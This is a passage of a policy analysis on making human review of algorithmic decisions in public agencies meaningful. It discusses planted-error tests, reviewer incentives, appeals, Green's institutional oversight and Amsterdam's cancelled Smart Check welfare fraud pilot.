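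## What can do the work that sign-off cannot

The remedy depends on why sign-off fails. Reviewers who miss wrong outputs need better evidence or a better procedure. A regulator can require a recruiter to open every application, for example, but the recruiter may still not notice that the tool has misread a foreign diploma. Reviewers who have reason to keep quiet about wrong outputs need different working conditions. A claimant who can't wait for an appeal needs money in the meantime. If the rule itself is unacceptable, somebody has to stop the agency from using it.

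### Warnings, first judgments and planted errors

The simplest remedy is to warn reviewers that the system makes mistakes, or that they will have to answer for the result. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested both warnings on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated another because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could discover these errors only by clicking through to an applicant's details.

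Some participants got only basic instructions. Others also read that similar systems had made errors, so they should check the ratings. The rest read that European law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

People warned about errors checked more. In the first task, they opened an average of 15 pages of detailed ratings, compared with 8 for those given basic instructions. But they did not choose better applicants. Every group averaged between 4.1 and 4.5 correct choices out of five, although those who had read about errors rated their own decisions more highly. Stressing responsibility had no detectable effect on checking or choices.

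Such high scores left little room for improvement, and the experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit. Participants who checked more tended to choose better, but this may be because careful people do both better. In the Joint Research Centre's later and much larger experiment, a warning about discrimination did not make professionals more cautious. An agency may as well give a warning, since it takes almost no effort, but should not count it as a safeguard.

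There is better evidence for asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the output. Green cites experiments in which this improved the decisions people made with an algorithm's help. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on public benefits for two American advocacy groups, cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which wrong outputs swayed people less if they had already judged the case themselves. An agency can also use the record to see how often the system changes caseworkers' minds, and about whom. But caseworkers have to decide every case unaided before the system can help them, which uses up much of the time it was supposed to save.

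None of this shows an agency how many errors its own staff catch. To find out, it can mix flags it knows to be wrong into their real work. If caseworkers reject 15 of 50 such flags, their catch rate is 30 per cent, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere between 17 and 43 per cent. With 200 flags and the same catch rate, the range would narrow to between 24 and 36 per cent. The agency also needs to plant correct flags, because otherwise a caseworker who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

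Planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a test made up of misspelt names shows only whether staff can spot misspelt names. An agency also can't plant a mistake that it doesn't recognise as one. The managers of Robodebt, for example, would probably not have included averaged incomes among the planted errors.

An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, called for randomised trials of human oversight for every high-risk system, and for a ban on any system whose biases the overseers could not prevent. It also described an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. A trial like the one in Dane County can show whether people decide better with a system than without it. Such a trial takes longer than planting errors and needs a way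 to measure how good the decisions are, but it could also reveal a harm that nobody thought to test for.

### Giving reviewers a reason to disagree

Caseworkers who can spot a wrong flag still need time to deal with it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that agencies set workloads that allow staff to evaluate each output, add staff as the number of outputs grows, and avoid rewarding speed. Time may not be enough, though, if caseworkers are blamed only for rejecting flags.

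If the agency requires written reasons for approvals as well as rejections, it should ask what evidence supports the decision apart from the system's output. "Rang the claimant, who confirmed she started work in May" is harder to paste into 40 files than a generic reason, and anyone who reopens the file can check it. Kupfer and colleagues mention earlier research that supports this approach, in which people performed better when they had to answer for how they made a decision, but not when they had to answer for its outcome, which a caseworker can't guarantee.

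Somebody then has to recheck a random sample of the files. In the earlier model of a reviewer's incentives, these rechecks made it worthwhile to reject a wrong flag. The people who do them should not have to meet the same targets as the reviewers, or the recheck could also become a formality.

Managers can learn from overrides too. If staff suddenly overrule the system less often, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want someone senior to find out why. The system may have improved, or the staff may have become too busy. If reviewers keep correcting the same mistake, someone with authority should change the system. Their example is an algorithm that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. Unless the algorithm is fixed, a patient's care depends on whether her caseworker remembers to correct the number.

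These proposals are sensible, but there is little direct evidence for them. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that existing research does not settle which techniques suit a benefits office. Cigna and Poland's job centres show that review can go badly when staff have no time and only disagreement takes effort, but not that removing those pressures would make staff catch most of the errors.

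### Protecting the claimant while she waits

When a US agency refuses or cuts someone's benefits, that person is generally entitled to notice, an explanation and a hearing before a human officer. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that the notices are often vague or contradictory, and that people can need several office visits or hours on the phone to clarify them. Explanations may leave out what the claimant would have to prove. A useful notice would tell her that a system flagged her because it found no payslip for March, and would say where to send one.

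An appeal hearing may not help if the officer has only the system's output to go on. According to Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, officers often defer to an algorithm, or can't reach a different result because the algorithm has replaced the other criteria. Suppose a system cuts a disabled woman's home care from 40 hours a week to 25, and she appeals. If the rules now define her need as whatever the system calculates, even an independent officer can only confirm the calculation. An appeal body needs to be independent of the agency and to have its own standard, such as whether she can wash and eat safely.

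She also needs her care or money to continue until the hearing. The benefits agency suspended 410 people, 210 of them wrongly. Suppose each had been receiving £210 a week and an appeal takes eight weeks. If all 410 appealed and their payments continued, the agency would pay £352,800 on time to people who were entitled to it and £336,000 to people who were not. It could try to recover the second sum, but threatening to do so would also frighten honest claimants who weren't sure of winning.

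Continued payments help only people who appeal, so the agency should also contact claimants before it suspends their payments. The evidence for this comes from scandals in which agencies failed to contact claimants, and it doesn't show how many would respond to a well-run attempt.

### Making the agency justify the system first

Better review and fairer appeals still leave the agency free to choose a bad system. Green therefore proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency has to justify an algorithm before using it. He doubts that training can make human oversight reliable, because agencies buy algorithms that predict better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. He argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. This is convincing when the reviewer and the system have the same facts, but a caseworker with a payslip may easily see that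 a flag is wrong.

In the first stage of Green's process, the agency writes a report answering two questions. The first is whether the algorithm should have any part in the decision. Some uses, which for Green include face recognition by the police, cross a "red line" and should be banned however accurate they are. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests for the task, predicts something the agency can measure properly, and is open to inspection. The more serious the consequences of an error, the stronger the evidence must be.

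| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or entirely automated | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

Deciding whether an applicant's circumstances are exceptional enough for a hardship grant takes a lot of discretion, unlike checking whether she is over 18. Even an accurate algorithm would therefore not be allowed to make that grant decision on its own.

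The agency would also have to test whether people can use the algorithm well. It would start with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then test the staff who would use the algorithm. It could adopt the algorithm only if these tests suggested that decisions would improve and that reviewers could do what the agency expected of them. Afterwards, it would keep monitoring reviewers' overrides for problems such as racial disparities. None of the oversight policies Green surveyed required such tests before use.

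In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and seeks approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The public review makes it harder for leaders to blame a caseworker later, because they will have publicly defended the decision to rely on her.

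Public approval is weaker protection for unpopular people. Few voters side with prisoners or claimants accused of fraud, and in the Dutch childcare scandal parliament failed the parents as badly as the officials did. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban would give benefit recipients a formal role from the design stage onwards. If recipients can't veto a system, they should at least be able to demand information from the agency and its contractors. The agency should pay them for this work without counting the money against their benefits, and give them more than the usual 30 days to comment on a system that took years to build.

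Johann Laux's 2023 paper on "institutionalised distrust" applies a principle of democratic government to the people who oversee AI. Democracies limit ministers' time in office and let courts check their decisions in case ministers prove unwise or dishonest. Laux similarly wants institutions to plan for incompetent or badly motivated overseers. Green's approach differs mainly in timing, because it requires proof that reviewers can do the job before an agency relies on them. The two approaches complement each other, since a reviewer who passes a test may later become bored or overworked.

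### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did much of what Green recommends before it used Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. MIT Technology Review investigated the project with the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, and the Pulitzer Center republished its account as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworkers' first check. Investigators would still examine each flagged application, so a flag would not automatically lead to a refusal. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find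 errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and thought the model could spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and excluded gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose scores are fairly easy to explain. It consulted its data protection officer, an expert commission on personal data and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved.

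The Participation Council, whose members included benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. It persuaded the city to remove some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it advised stopping the project. It argued that examining everybody's data this way was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city measured bias by comparing the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. The city chose this measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Its first model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch ones. Measured by the share of flags that were wrong, the same model was biased against Dutch people, at 40 per cent compared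 with 33 per cent for non-Dutch applicants.

The city then reweighted the training data. Among past applicants with errors, it gave less weight to those with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. It did the reverse among applicants without errors. This weakened the link the model had learned between errors and facts that tend to correlate with nationality. The table combines the two accounts of what happened.

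| Who screened the applications | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model | Men (by 14%), non-Dutch nationals (by about 30%) and people with non-Western nationalities (almost twice as likely) |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Little difference between Western and non-Western nationalities, but still men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women (by 22%), Dutch nationals and parents |

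Before the pilot, the city stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model was better than staff at choosing applications to investigate and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, this time with real consequences. According to the journalists, the model led to more investigations than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

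Lighthouse Reports suspects that the city set the threshold for flagging people too low. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

According to the city's own, more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, a research site, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. If the model replaced them, as Lighthouse Reports maintains, the city could compare the model's results only with those from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

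The pilot may also have been too small to measure bias. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 61 of 800 women and 50 of 800 men. Women would then be 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. These counts are invented, because the published accounts give only the percentage, but they show how the pilot could plausibly have failed to establish either that the model was biased or that it was not.

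In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city could not rule out that the model discriminated, and he later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing. The council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What people learned from it

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about one more year to improve the model. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who had worked on it, later ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, though he wondered whether the city had merely started with too complicated a system. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, objected that abandoning the model was also a decision, because it sent the city back to caseworkers whose choices were biased as well. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people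 hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

Berkers and Chen have a point, since Amsterdam has several times postponed the report it promised on human bias in its welfare process. But as Green notes, an agency that rejects an algorithm can still change the old process. The city had measured which groups its caseworkers wrongly flagged, and could have used those figures to retrain the caseworkers.

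Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the project was a mistake from the start. He warned that fixing bias by nationality could leave or create hard-to-detect bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women in certain districts. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, considers it almost impossible to prevent all discrimination in algorithms, partly because people can only really establish it after it has happened. The same problem applies to caseworkers, so it doesn't rule out using an algorithm, but it is a reason to test on old applications, where mistakes hurt nobody, for as long as possible.

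Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* credits Amsterdam with following every piece of advice in the responsible-AI playbook. But the city had continued against the advice of the Participation Council, which represented applicants, and it told the elected city council about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. The Participation Council's main objection was that the search was out of proportion to the amount of fraud, which more bias tests could not answer. Elected politicians could have weighed that objection in 2022, before the city had done most of the work, and Green's second stage exists for this purpose.

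The investigators at the end of the process could not have answered the objection either. They could clear an innocent applicant, but only after asking for her bank statements and perhaps delaying her money. The pilot did at least serve its purpose as a test, and the city set a better example than Robodebt by publishing its model, sharing its results with journalists and stopping when it could not show that the model was fair.

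### When careful review costs as much as deciding

Once an agency pays for these remedies, its system may no longer save anything. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise agencies to count the cost of oversight before they adopt a system, because that cost will probably offset some of the efficiency they hope for. The table assumes that an agency receives 10,000 applications and that a caseworker needs an hour to decide one unaided and an hour to recheck a decision.

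| How staff use the system | Staff hours | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| No system | 10,000 | 0 |
| Approve its output after 5 minutes | 833 | 9,167 |
| Review each case for 50 minutes | 8,333 | 1,667 |
| The same, and recheck one decision in twenty | 8,833 | 1,167 |
| The same, and recheck one decision in four | 10,833 | −833 |

Most of the saving in the second row comes from not reviewing the cases, so an agency that promises Parliament careful review should not also promise the Treasury 9,167 hours. The comparison in the last row is slightly biased against the system, because unaided caseworkers make mistakes too and their decisions should also be rechecked. If the agency rechecked a quarter of the decisions either way, the system would still save 1,667 hours.

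A system that only picks 500 of the 10,000 files for attention saves time even if staff review all 500 properly.

If proper review leaves little or no saving, the agency needs some other reason to use the system, such as evidence that its staff make better decisions with it, as child welfare workers did in one field experiment. Without such evidence, the agency would be taking a risk with other people's lives for no demonstrated benefit. It should then do without the system, especially where a mistake could ruin someone before an appeal and reviewers have no evidence of their own.

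The balance changes when people are already suffering from delay. Suppose the 10,000 applicants face a ten-week wait and most have savings for one week. The agency could let a system grant the clear cases. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also suggest that agencies consider presuming in the applicant's favour when they can't review a case in time. If the agency paid everyone £210 a week from the end of the second week, and nine in ten were entitled, 9,000 people would get their money eight weeks sooner. The other 1,000 would be overpaid £1.68 million in total, and the agency would have to write off most of it.

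The safe default for an asylum seeker is to let her stay until somebody has properly read her case. A child protection office has no safe default, because leaving a child at home and removing her can both do lasting harm. A system that moves the most alarming reports to the front of the queue could help there even if it is sometimes wrong, as long as a person reads every report soon afterwards.

De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam's data scientists instead build an algorithm to look for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. It would raise questions about privacy, and caseworkers would still have to decide the claims. But if it picked the wrong person, she would receive a letter inviting her to apply for money she wasn't entitled to, and she could ignore the letter.
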